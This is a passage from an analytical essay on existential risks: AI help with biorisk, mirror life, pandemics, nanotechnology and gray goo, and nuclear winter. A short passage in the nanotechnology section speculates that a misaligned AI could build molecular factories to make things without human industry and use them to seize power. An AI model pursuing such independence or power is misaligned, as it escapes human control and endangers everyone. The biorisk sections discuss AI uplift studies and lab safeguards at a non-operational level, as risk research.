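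The most questionable assumption is that every attempt succeeds. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the 700 years would become 700,000. Sotos would answer that E counts only people who have the complete ability, including the means of delivery. That makes the formula correct by definition, but then the number of people who publish genetics papers is a poor estimate of E.

Sotos defines the end of civilization as the loss of so much advanced technology that people could no longer send signals to other stars. Survivors could rebuild, so this is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. He cites an earlier model by Cooper in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. That implies a thousand attacks in the first year, but extinction takes 8,000 years on average, partly because the number of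 attackers shrinks with the population.

### What AI adds

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, used his formula to argue that AI would hardly matter. If 3,000 biologists could already end civilization, adding one AI as likely as each of them to do so in a given year would shorten the median survival time by only 28 days. He calculated that an AI with a 5% chance of ending civilization each year would be equivalent to about 50,000 extra biologists. He thought that 50,000 more people with this ability would appear before such an AI. By his formula, though, adding that AI to the 3,000 biologists would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. AI could also increase the danger by giving many more people the ability to end civilization.

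AI chatbots could help people who know little biology make pathogens, which would increase the number of people able to do so. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* sees a stark difference between getting an answer already assembled and having to search for the pieces. Biological design tools, which can predict the structure of proteins and help design new ones, are more useful to experts and might extend what anyone can make. Direct evidence has been limited. In 2024, the review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that existing studies were often speculative and that the models of the time did not appear to pose an immediate risk.

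*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment so far, a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques.

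Four of the 77 participants with access to AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The models often gave wrong details. Participants who used AI more did no better at the one task where this could be tested, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

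It remains quite possible that the models tested helped novices modestly, though a large effect looks unlikely. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and people with AI were ahead at 21 of them. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on them.

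The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, because the laboratory supplied equipment and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. In other ways it may understate the danger. The models date from mid-2025, which is old by AI standards, and the participants were novices. Someone with training could ask better questions and recognize more of the wrong answers.

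Anthropic and OpenAI have each set two thresholds for this kind of help. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons, and the higher one covers more dangerous help to experts or states. In 2025 each company put stronger safeguards on a model as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. Anthropic's model, Claude Opus 4, was among those available in the trial. The trial's weak result is consistent with the company's caution, since a safeguard is worth having before anyone has proved the danger. But the trial is a reason not to treat high scores on written biology tests as proof that a novice could do the work.

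### Mirror life

Mirror life, which the Bulletin warns about, is the most radical case of a designed organism. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth almost exclusively uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of all such molecules. The World Health Organization (WHO) explains in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that evolution could not produce such an organism from existing life, because it cannot reverse all the molecules at once.

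A mirror bacterium might escape immune systems, the viruses that attack bacteria and most antibiotics, because all of these depend on the shape of molecules. It could infect people, animals and plants, and it could persist in soil or water without needing to pass from person to person. According to the WHO, a few existing antibiotics might work and scientists could probably develop vaccines, but protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

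The danger of mirror bacteria is inferred from known biology, because nobody has made a mirror organism. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that such a bacterium could use fewer of the nutrients around it. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers think its reversed structure might help it avoid the immune system but also make some kinds of infection harder. These doubts make catastrophe less certain, but they are hard to resolve safely because the most direct test would be to build the organism.

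In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create these organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of the scientists had earlier hoped to make them. The group thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away, and BBC Science Focus gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

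Funders and scientific bodies have responded quickly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have ruled out funding research aimed at mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. Public funders in the United States, China and Europe had previously supported early mirror biology, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). As of October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) knew of no researchers trying to create mirror bacteria.

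Mirror life is unusually easy to give up. Its main benefit would be making mirror molecules for drugs, and chemists can already make these without a living cell. The Carnegie Endowment therefore thinks a ban need not hold back useful research. Such a ban is the kind of relinquishment Joy wanted, but people would lose far less than by giving up AI or biotechnology as a whole.

Restraint by scientists may not last, however. Some of those who wrote the warning argued in Think Global Health that it has to become durable policy, because a determined attacker would be hard to stop once the technology was feasible. A participant at the GESDA event favored "adaptive governance" of the research that leads up to a mirror cell, meaning oversight that changes with the technology. RAND's 2026 report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* says this would offer little protection, because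 there are few reliable warning signs and it might already be too late for containment after the first successful experiment. RAND wants the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers so that nobody builds a mirror cell. If the scientists are right about the danger, RAND's position is stronger, since adapting requires time to learn from mistakes.

### Whether a pandemic could kill everyone

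A pandemic can kill a very large share of humanity and still fall far short of extinction. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, calculates in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If the pathogen infected only 99% of the world's eight billion people and killed 99.99% of those infected, about 81 million would survive, including 80 million who were never infected.

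Many people would be hard for a pathogen to reach. Some live on remote islands or work at polar stations. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* also points to people in bunkers, and argues that a biological catastrophe would probably not cause human extinction. Others would isolate themselves once they learned of the outbreak. Thorstad cites an estimate that simple public health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province had reduced COVID-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. Immune systems also differ, so some people would probably survive an infection that killed nearly everyone else.

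Disease also seems to have rarely driven other species extinct. Thorstad found only one confirmed case among mammals, a rat on Christmas Island. But the historical record contains no engineered pathogens, so it is much better evidence about natural diseases than about engineered ones.

Thorstad mainly criticizes Ord, who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 by 2100. Ord describes laboratory escapes, weapons programs and cheaper biotechnology, all of which skeptics accept. Thorstad argues that none of this shows that anyone could make a pathogen capable of ending humanity's prospects, and that Ord gives no other argument for it. Thorstad also cites experts who expect a bioterrorist attack to involve a poor strain and crude delivery, and to kill far fewer people than in the scenarios usually imagined.

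A commenter on the essay answered that Ord's estimate covers the whole period to 2100, and that biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is today. Nobody could have direct evidence of that yet. This is a fair reply to the argument from past weapons programs, but it doesn't justify any particular number, and defenses will also improve by 2085. The commenter also objected to Thorstad's use of COVID-19 as a guide to natural pandemics, because the worrying cases are diseases that kill most of the people they infect.

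Isolation might not protect remote communities. A disease that spread for a long time before anyone fell ill could reach them before they closed themselves off. Isolated communities also often depend on outside supplies, and an attacker might deliberately target survivors. Vermeer's team judged a pandemic a plausible extinction threat because they thought someone could probably design an attack with nearly 100% lethality. They saw communities that isolated themselves as the main obstacle to extinction.

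A single contagious disease still looks very unlikely to cause human extinction, because people would survive if isolation worked in even a few places. Mirror bacteria would be more worrying if they behaved as scientists fear, because they might spread through the environment and destroy crops even where borders were closed. An engineered pandemic could also be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone if civilization never recovered, and recovery would depend on what remained for the survivors to rebuild with.

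### Defenses

Some defenses reduce the number of people able to build a pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. Ord reported in 2020 that companies screened about 80% of orders, mostly by choice. The main argument for making screening compulsory is that any gap weakens the protection for everyone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* proposes extending customer checks to special reagents and to AI software for designing enzymes, so that they would also cover work towards mirror life. The 1972 convention on biological weapons offers less protection than one might hope, because it has a tiny staff and no effective way to check whether its members comply.

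Screening cannot stop a natural pandemic or a state that makes its own DNA, so countries also need to notice an outbreak early. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found 30 days sooner is about a thousand times smaller. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage, which might reveal a disease before many people are sick. But early detection only helps if somebody acts on it, and Sotos points out that the decision to respond can fail even where the technology exists.

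Vaccines take months at best, because scientists have to identify the pathogen before they can design, test and manufacture one. Masks, respirators and filtered air work against many airborne diseases even when nobody has identified the pathogen. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, cutting transmission by more than two-thirds makes the outbreak shrink. If each would infect ten, the reduction has to exceed 90%, which would be hard to achieve with ordinary masks and distancing. Better respirators might be enough if people wore them properly.

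Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who co-wrote the warning about mirror life, and his colleagues have argued that the first priority is to protect the workers who supply food, water, power and policing. If these workers stayed at home out of fear, people could die from the breakdown of those services as well as from the disease. Their protective equipment has to be stockpiled before a pandemic starts, because every country would then try to buy it at the same time.

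## Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter). Most of it today is materials science. For example, manufacturers use carbon nanotubes, which are extremely thin cylinders of carbon, to make other materials stronger or better at conducting electricity. Some nanomaterials may harm people who inhale them, but that is an ordinary industrial hazard. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found arguments that molecular nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe, but none that other kinds could.

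Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", tiny mobile machines that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern and could build copies of themselves. In a more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), he analyzed factories that might fit on a desk. Devices inside would take in simple molecules, carry each one to the object under construction and hold it in the right position to react. Larger machines would then join the pieces into bigger parts until the product was finished. Drexler calculated that such a "nanofactory" could make a one-kilogram object in less than three hours, and that a production system could double itself about as quickly. Much of the literature calls this kind of production molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing.

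Mobile, self-replicating nanomachines that fed on natural materials might consume the biosphere, a scenario called "gray goo". Nanofactories could not do that, but they might let a state or a small group make new weapons cheaply and fast.

### The arithmetic of gray goo

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the physicist Freeman Dyson raised concerns about self-reproducing machines as early as 1972, in a lecture. Drexler made these concerns famous by warning that replicators tougher than real bacteria could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

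The first detailed calculation came from Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Robert Freitas worked at Zyvex, a company that hoped to develop molecular nanotechnology. He estimated that the simplest machine able to live off the environment would contain about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10^−18 kg and take at least 100 seconds or so to copy itself. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. Ordinary rock contains far too little usable energy to power such machines, so they would have to eat living things, which contain both carbon to build with and fuel. All living things together contain about 1.1 × 10^15 kg of carbon. The number of doublings needed to turn that much carbon into machines is

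log₂(1.1 × 10^15 ÷ 1.7 × 10^−18) ≈ 109

At 100 seconds each, 109 doublings take about three hours.

| Doublings | Time since release | Total mass of replicators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.7 × 10^−18 kg |
| 40 | 1 hour 7 minutes | 2 milligrams |
| 59 | 1 hour 38 minutes | 1 kilogram |
| 95 | 2 hours 38 minutes | 67 million tonnes |
| 109 | 3 hours 2 minutes | 1.1 trillion tonnes |

For more than an hour there would be almost nothing to see, and nearly all the destruction would happen in the last few minutes. But this calculation assumes that every machine always has energy and raw materials within reach, and that nothing overheats.

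### What would slow it down

Heat is the most important limit. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 million joules. Converting the whole biosphere, about 5 × 10^15 kg, would release 5 × 10^23 joules. If the Earth's surface warmed by 4°C, it would radiate roughly 10^16 watts more into space, about 500 times as much power as humanity uses. At that rate, radiating the heat away would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months. Replicators that tried to finish in two weeks would heat the surface to around the boiling point of water and destroy their own food.

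The 20-month estimate may be too long, because it assumes that all living matter becomes machinery, and carbon makes up only 23% of that mass. If the replicators used only the carbon, people would have between four and five months by the same calculation, still far longer than three hours.

Heat would not slow the replicators' early growth. In one of Freitas's examples, it becomes a constraint only once they weigh about 50 million tonnes, a mass they could reach in under three hours. The limit also depends on how efficient the machines are. Drexler thought very careful designs might release only a thousandth as much heat, in which case the final doubling could take less than 20 minutes without boiling anything. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and thought machines able to digest every kind of living matter would probably be inefficient.

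Scarce elements would also slow replication. Drexler's designs contain between 4% and 8% sulfur by weight, whereas the human body contains about 0.2%. Freitas calculated that waiting for enough sulfur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, or about five days instead of three hours. But a designer could probably reduce the amount of sulfur needed.

Distance is a weak barrier to self-replicating nanomachines. Drifting on the wind from a single site, they would need at least three weeks to reach the other side of the world. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that time to about 40 minutes.

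Replicators could avoid producing noticeable heat by working slowly, but then plants would have time to grow back. Freitas estimated that the replicators would have to destroy between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year to outpace natural regrowth. People could also find them by sampling soil and water.

Freitas's most worrying case is "gray dust", airborne replicators that would run on sunlight and take their carbon from the air. They could destroy the biosphere without consuming it, by blocking the sunlight that plants need. In his example, the dust blocks 1% of the light after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days. Existing instruments would first detect the dimming at the 1% level, three and a half hours before near-total darkness. More sensitive dust monitors might give a much earlier warning. The replicators would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen,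 oxygen and nitrogen, which he considered possible in theory but very difficult.

A defense must also stop replicators once it has detected them. Freitas proposed fleets of defensive nanorobots, some of which would sweep dust from the air with very fine nets. A member of an internet mailing list objected that such a defense would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that gray goo could have destroyed the world many times over before anyone built it. Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, replied that existing infrared sensors could already find very small hot spots, which addresses detection but not removal. Bostrom thought a destructive nanorobot would be considerably easier to develop than an effective defense, which would leave the world vulnerable for a period.

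Freitas's limits make it very unlikely that any design now known could end the world in three hours. People could still lose a longer contest, because the defenses he proposes require technology at least as good as the attacker's.

### Why a factory would not need free-living replicators

Gray goo is unlikely to begin as a factory accident unless someone has already built machines that can survive outdoors. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers would have no reason to build such machines. A machine that lives in the wild has to find and process many different materials, generate its own power and carry all its own instructions. A factory needs none of these abilities because its owner supplies purified chemicals, electricity and a data file. Factories can still build more factories, so production can grow exponentially, but only while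 the owner keeps supplying them. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called such factories simpler and more efficient than self-replicating machines, and complained that fear of gray goo had drawn attention away from strategic competition between states.

This is a good argument against an accident. In 1986 Drexler had warned that one laboratory accident might be enough. For further protection, engineers could make machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or design them so that almost any copying error would disable them.

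The argument that factories are more efficient is weaker against malice, because someone who wanted to destroy the biosphere would not care about efficiency. Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that somebody would probably try to make gray goo eventually, although he and Drexler expected other dangers to come first. Bostrom adds that armies might accept risks that a responsible engineer would avoid, much as nuclear technology led to arsenals on high alert as well as power stations.

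### Cheap weapons

Drexler and Phoenix were more worried about what a nanofactory could make. If it could use common materials to make everything that modern industry produces, a country would no longer need a large industrial base to arm itself. Designers could also build and test a new weapon within hours. Open Philanthropy guessed that the most dangerous products would include new kinds of drones and cheaper centrifuges for enriching uranium.

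If a one-kilogram factory and its copies doubled in number every 10,000 seconds, there would be a million factories after 20 doublings, or a little over two days, and a billion after 30, or about three and a half days. Based on Freitas's figure for heat, the last doubling on the way to a million factories would take about five billion watts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The last doubling on the way to a billion would take a thousand times as much, which is more than all the world's power stations now generate. A state could therefore expand production very quickly, but it would soon run short of electricity.

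Such speed could upset deterrence. If one country got even a few weeks ahead, its rivals might attack its factories first, fearing that it would soon be unbeatable. Reason's *The End of Humanity* reports that Phoenix and Michael Treder made this argument at the 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. Treder also thought that nanofactories could eliminate most jobs, and that the resulting disorder could help a dictator take over the world. Phoenix thought attack looked much easier than defense but wanted more research on the question.

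Another message on the mailing list argued that familiar weapons built with nanotechnology, such as superior fighter jets and mass-produced nuclear weapons, would matter long before replicators did. This seems right, since drones and centrifuges already exist and a factory would only have to make them more cheaply. It also means that nanotechnology would often be a risk factor rather than a direct cause of catastrophe. For example, more uranium centrifuges would make nuclear war more likely.

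### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. He was a leading supporter of nanotechnology research, but he thought assemblers were physically impossible. In a 2001 article he argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit, because they would also be made of atoms, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they moved.

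*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men in a chemistry magazine. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the "fingers" that Smalley said assemblers would need to handle individual atoms. His machines would move whole reactive molecules into position, and the atoms within them would stay bonded to their neighbors during the reaction. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, as do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

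Smalley then asked what would replace the fingers. If the machine used enzymes, he argued, it would need water, and water-based chemistry cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials important to modern technology. If it worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and that mechanical devices would bring molecules together in the right position and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably.

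Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley also overstated how much enzymes depend on water, since chemists have found some that work in other solvents. But he asked a good question about the list of reactions, which Drexler could answer only with calculations and comparisons to known chemistry. Smalley went too far in treating the lack of a working method as proof that none could exist. None of the experts Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the letters had settled the matter.

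The US Congress requested an official assessment, which the National Research Council published as *A Matter of Size* (2006). According to Open Philanthropy's account of it, the council's committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them. It concluded that nobody could yet predict which reactions such factories could perform, how fast and efficiently they would work, or how many errors they would make. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive two years earlier. It reported finding no evidence for such machines in peer-reviewed research, but discussed the subject on only two pages.

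### What is still missing

Researchers have made progress along two routes. The "soft" route uses biological molecules that assemble themselves in liquid. Scientists can fold DNA into chosen three-dimensional shapes, some with moving parts. Protein design has advanced even faster. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and in 2025 his laboratory published enzymes designed with the help of AI. These enzymes catalyze multi-step reactions. Smalley said an assembler would need this kind of chemical control, although the enzymes exercise it in water.

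On the "hard" route, scientists use the tip of a scanning probe microscope to move atoms one at a time. Researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name this way. The method is precise but far too slow for manufacturing. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so placing one atom per second would take more than a quadrillion years. Drexler hoped that each of his devices would perform a million operations per second. Even at that rate, making one gram in 10,000 seconds would take about five trillion devices working at once.

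A general-purpose factory would need to build most of its own machinery with almost no errors. If each operation placed one atom and failed one time in a million, a machine of 70 million atoms would contain about 70 errors. Engineers can design around some faults, as they do in computers, but they would first have to know which faults matter. They would also need a large set of reliable reactions and a way to combine power, transport and control in one system.

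Drexler expects to reach advanced nanotechnology by using soft machines to build hard ones. The physicist Richard Jones, a prominent critic, told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, though he could not rule it out. The main gap is between biological machines, which work in enormous numbers but are floppy and wet, and scanning probes, which can place individual atoms but can only work a few at a time. As of 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a machine that combines these advantages and can make a wide range of large products.

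In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) describe the technology as being at an early stage, with applications mostly confined to specialized fields. They add that older, speculative papers still dominate the literature and often don't adequately cover recent advances and practical limits.

### Why nanotechnology has faded from the lists

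In 2008, participants at the Oxford conference gave nanotechnology weapons a median 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, but many recent lists of existential risks omit nanotechnology. The simplest explanation is that the dangerous machines have not appeared, while AI and biotechnology have advanced quickly. Joy's twenty-year forecast has failed. In interviews for the 2015 review, Drexler and Phoenix suggested that a dangerous form of the technology might be possible within a decade if there were heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. Neither condition was met in that decade, so their forecast remains untested.

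The word "nanotechnology" also changed meaning. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion in 2015, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort anywhere to build molecular factories. Scientists who worked on nanomaterials had good reason to avoid being associated with gray goo, and Smalley openly worried that talk of it would reduce public support for the field. As a result, few people studied the risk. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* cites researcher Ben Snodin's estimate that the equivalent of about one person worked full time on nanotechnology strategy in 2022.

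Snodin guessed that there was a 20–70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible and a 4–5% chance that it would arrive by 2040. He called the second guess unstable. By these estimates, if the technology is possible, it has a 6–25% chance of arriving by 2040. That is a reason to rank it below AI and pandemics, but it would still be a large probability for something that could destabilize every military balance in the world. 80,000 Hours also expects clear warning signs, such as new companies entering the field, and thinks people could prepare once they saw them.

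### Whether advanced AI could bring it back

The best remaining argument for counting nanotechnology as an existential risk is that AI might develop it. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) point out in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* that AI can solve scientific problems that people had failed to solve for years. Their example is AlphaFold 2, an AI system that made a breakthrough in predicting protein shapes. They suggest, more speculatively, that AI might also speed up progress towards molecular factories. If millions of automated researchers worked on the problem, the lack of human interest since the 1990s would no longer hold back progress. A misaligned AI might also have reason to build such factories, since they would let it make things without depending on human industry.

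Skeptics can reply that intelligence is no help if the machines are physically impossible, and nobody has shown that they are possible. Even if they are, AlphaFold is a poor precedent. Its developers trained it on many thousands of protein structures that scientists had determined experimentally over decades, and no comparable collection exists for reactions between mechanically positioned molecules. An AI would first need to run many experiments on these reactions, and the speed of laboratory equipment would limit how quickly it could do so. Jones blames slow progress mainly on the difficulty of the science, not on a shortage of money or interest. If he is right, extra thinking would help less than it does in mathematics or programming.

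Better simulations could replace some of the experiments, and an AI might find a route that people have overlooked. These possibilities are reasons not to rule the technology out, but they don't indicate when it might arrive.

80,000 Hours argues that AI able to automate science would transform the world with or without nanotechnology. An AI that could design a molecular factory could probably also design pathogens or break into computer networks, which would require fewer new discoveries. If it used nanotechnology to take power, any estimate of the risk from AI would already include that catastrophe, so counting it again under nanotechnology would inflate the total. In Open Philanthropy's older assessment, the experts interviewed thought that anyone watching the field closely would see dangerous capabilities coming, unless a government developed them in secret. This could prove too optimistic,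 because observers would be less likely to have advance warning if AI did most of the research inside a single company.

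## How severe nuclear war and climate change could be

Nuclear weapons exist, and scientists have measured global warming for decades, so the three newer dangers can be compared with these two. But the worst outcomes of nuclear war and climate change are still very uncertain. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill anywhere from under 200 million to over two billion people, depending largely on how much smoke rose above the clouds.

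### From burning cities to famine

The heat of a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometers away, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If enough fuel burns at once, the fires may merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and consumes nearly everything flammable. The atomic bomb caused one in Hiroshima in 1945, and conventional bombs caused others in Hamburg and Dresden. The Hiroshima fire released an estimated ten times as much energy as the bomb.

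Smoke from such fires contains soot, which absorbs sunlight. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes soot within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which typically begins 10 to 15 kilometers up, has almost no rain, and sunlight heats the soot there, making it rise further. It can stay there for years and shade the whole planet. In the 1980s scientists named the resulting cold and darkness "nuclear winter".

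*Extinction of the human species* cites the best-known estimates of how many people would starve, which come from Lili Xia and colleagues (2022). They put six amounts of soot into a climate model and used the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight to simulate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. A separate model covered ocean fishing. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and use up their stores in the first year. They calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year at 1,911 calories a day, if everyone else got nothing.

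| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons exploded over cities | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
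| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia. In the smallest war, the world's crops provide about 7% fewer calories over the first five years. In the largest, they provide about 90% fewer in the third and fourth years, and the air over farmland cools by as much as 14.8°C.

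The famine figures depend heavily on what people do. In the model, about 5% of people (some 350 million) would be short of food even without a war if countries stopped trading it. That is more than the 255 million in the first row, which assumes that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. If people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally around the world, there would be enough for everyone even after the 47-million-tonne war, but no such measures would be enough after the largest war.

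Xia's team left out some things that would help, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that grow without sunlight. They also left out fuel and fertilizer shortages, radioactive contamination and damage to the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites simulations in which five million tonnes of soot destroy about 40% of the world's ozone, nearly twice as much as in earlier studies. With 150 million tonnes, the peak loss is about 75%.

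Even the worst case falls short of extinction. About 1.4 billion people would still have food, out of the 2010 population of 6.7 billion that the study used. Most countries could not feed their people, but Australia could because its wheat would suffer much less, and New Zealand would be less affected than most. *No Place to Hide?* also predicts that the Southern Hemisphere would fare better, because most likely targets are in the north. A war on this scale could be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recovered or if something else then killed them.

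### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

Xia's team took the amounts of soot from earlier work instead of simulating the fires, and scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons dispute those amounts. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the hundred-weapon war, from the fireballs to the climate, in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). When they placed five million tonnes of soot at a height of 9 to 13 kilometers, their climate model gave results similar to those of earlier studies. But their simulated fires produced only 3.7 million tonnes. Nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometers, where the weather soon removed it, and they found no nuclear winter.

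The main disagreement is therefore about the fires, not about what soot would do once it was high enough. The climate scientist Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, ended too soon, and ignored the heat that water vapor releases when it condenses. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner and colleagues tested more fuel loads and defended their choice of wind and duration, but agreed that condensation needed more research. They also conceded that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but thought one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centers, where most buildings are concrete.

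Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, showed that the climate effects depend heavily on how much fuel burns. If each fire burned 10 kilograms of material per square meter, the soot quickly left the atmosphere and did not cool the planet. With 160 kilograms per square meter and a hundred simultaneous firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

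Condensation also affects how high soot rises. When Wagman's team switched it off in their simulations, the soot collected about 8 kilometers up instead of 15. Simulations published in 2022 suggest that a dry plume in the tropics would have to be at least 60°C hotter than the surrounding air, a kilometer above the ground, to reach the stratosphere. The simulated dry plumes were less than 30°C hotter, but moist ones reached the stratosphere. These findings are a serious problem for the Los Alamos result, though they do not show that a modern concrete city would produce a firestorm.

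Wildfires provide a small natural test of nuclear winter models. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Australian fires in 2019 put 0.9 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, of which 2.5% was soot. Satellite observations showed the smoke rising as sunlight warmed it, which is what the models predict. But even the smallest war in the table would involve about 220 times as much soot.

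Cheung and colleagues also tested whether a climate model from a different family would give similar results to the earlier ones. They injected between 12 and 24 million tonnes of soot and again found years of cooling and reduced rainfall. However, more than two-thirds of the soot never rose above about 15 kilometers and was gone within a year. With 24 million tonnes, the planet was about 0.6°C cooler than normal between the sixth and fifteenth years. With 12 million, the planet was briefly warmer in the first summer. This model represents the stratosphere crudely and became unstable above about 40 million tonnes, so it cannot be used to test the worst case.

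Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists' views in this dispute largely depend on where they work. University scientists tend to predict severe cooling, which would make a nuclear first strike self-defeating, and weapons scientists tend to doubt it. Ross sides with the university scientists. The weapons laboratories' interest in the outcome is a good reason to check their work, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Wagman's team works at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, and its results when fuel is plentiful support the prediction of cooling.

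Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee ran no models of its own and did not cover radioactive fallout. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and in how societies would respond, and noted that uncertainty accumulates at each stage from explosion to famine. The committee wanted many research groups to run the same scenarios on different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

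The committee also thought that a country at war was more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's. The estimate of five billion deaths therefore applies to an exceptionally large war on cities that sends a great deal of soot into the stratosphere, and not to wars between Russia and the United States in general.

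### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to join. China has more than 600 warheads and could have about 1,000 by 2030.

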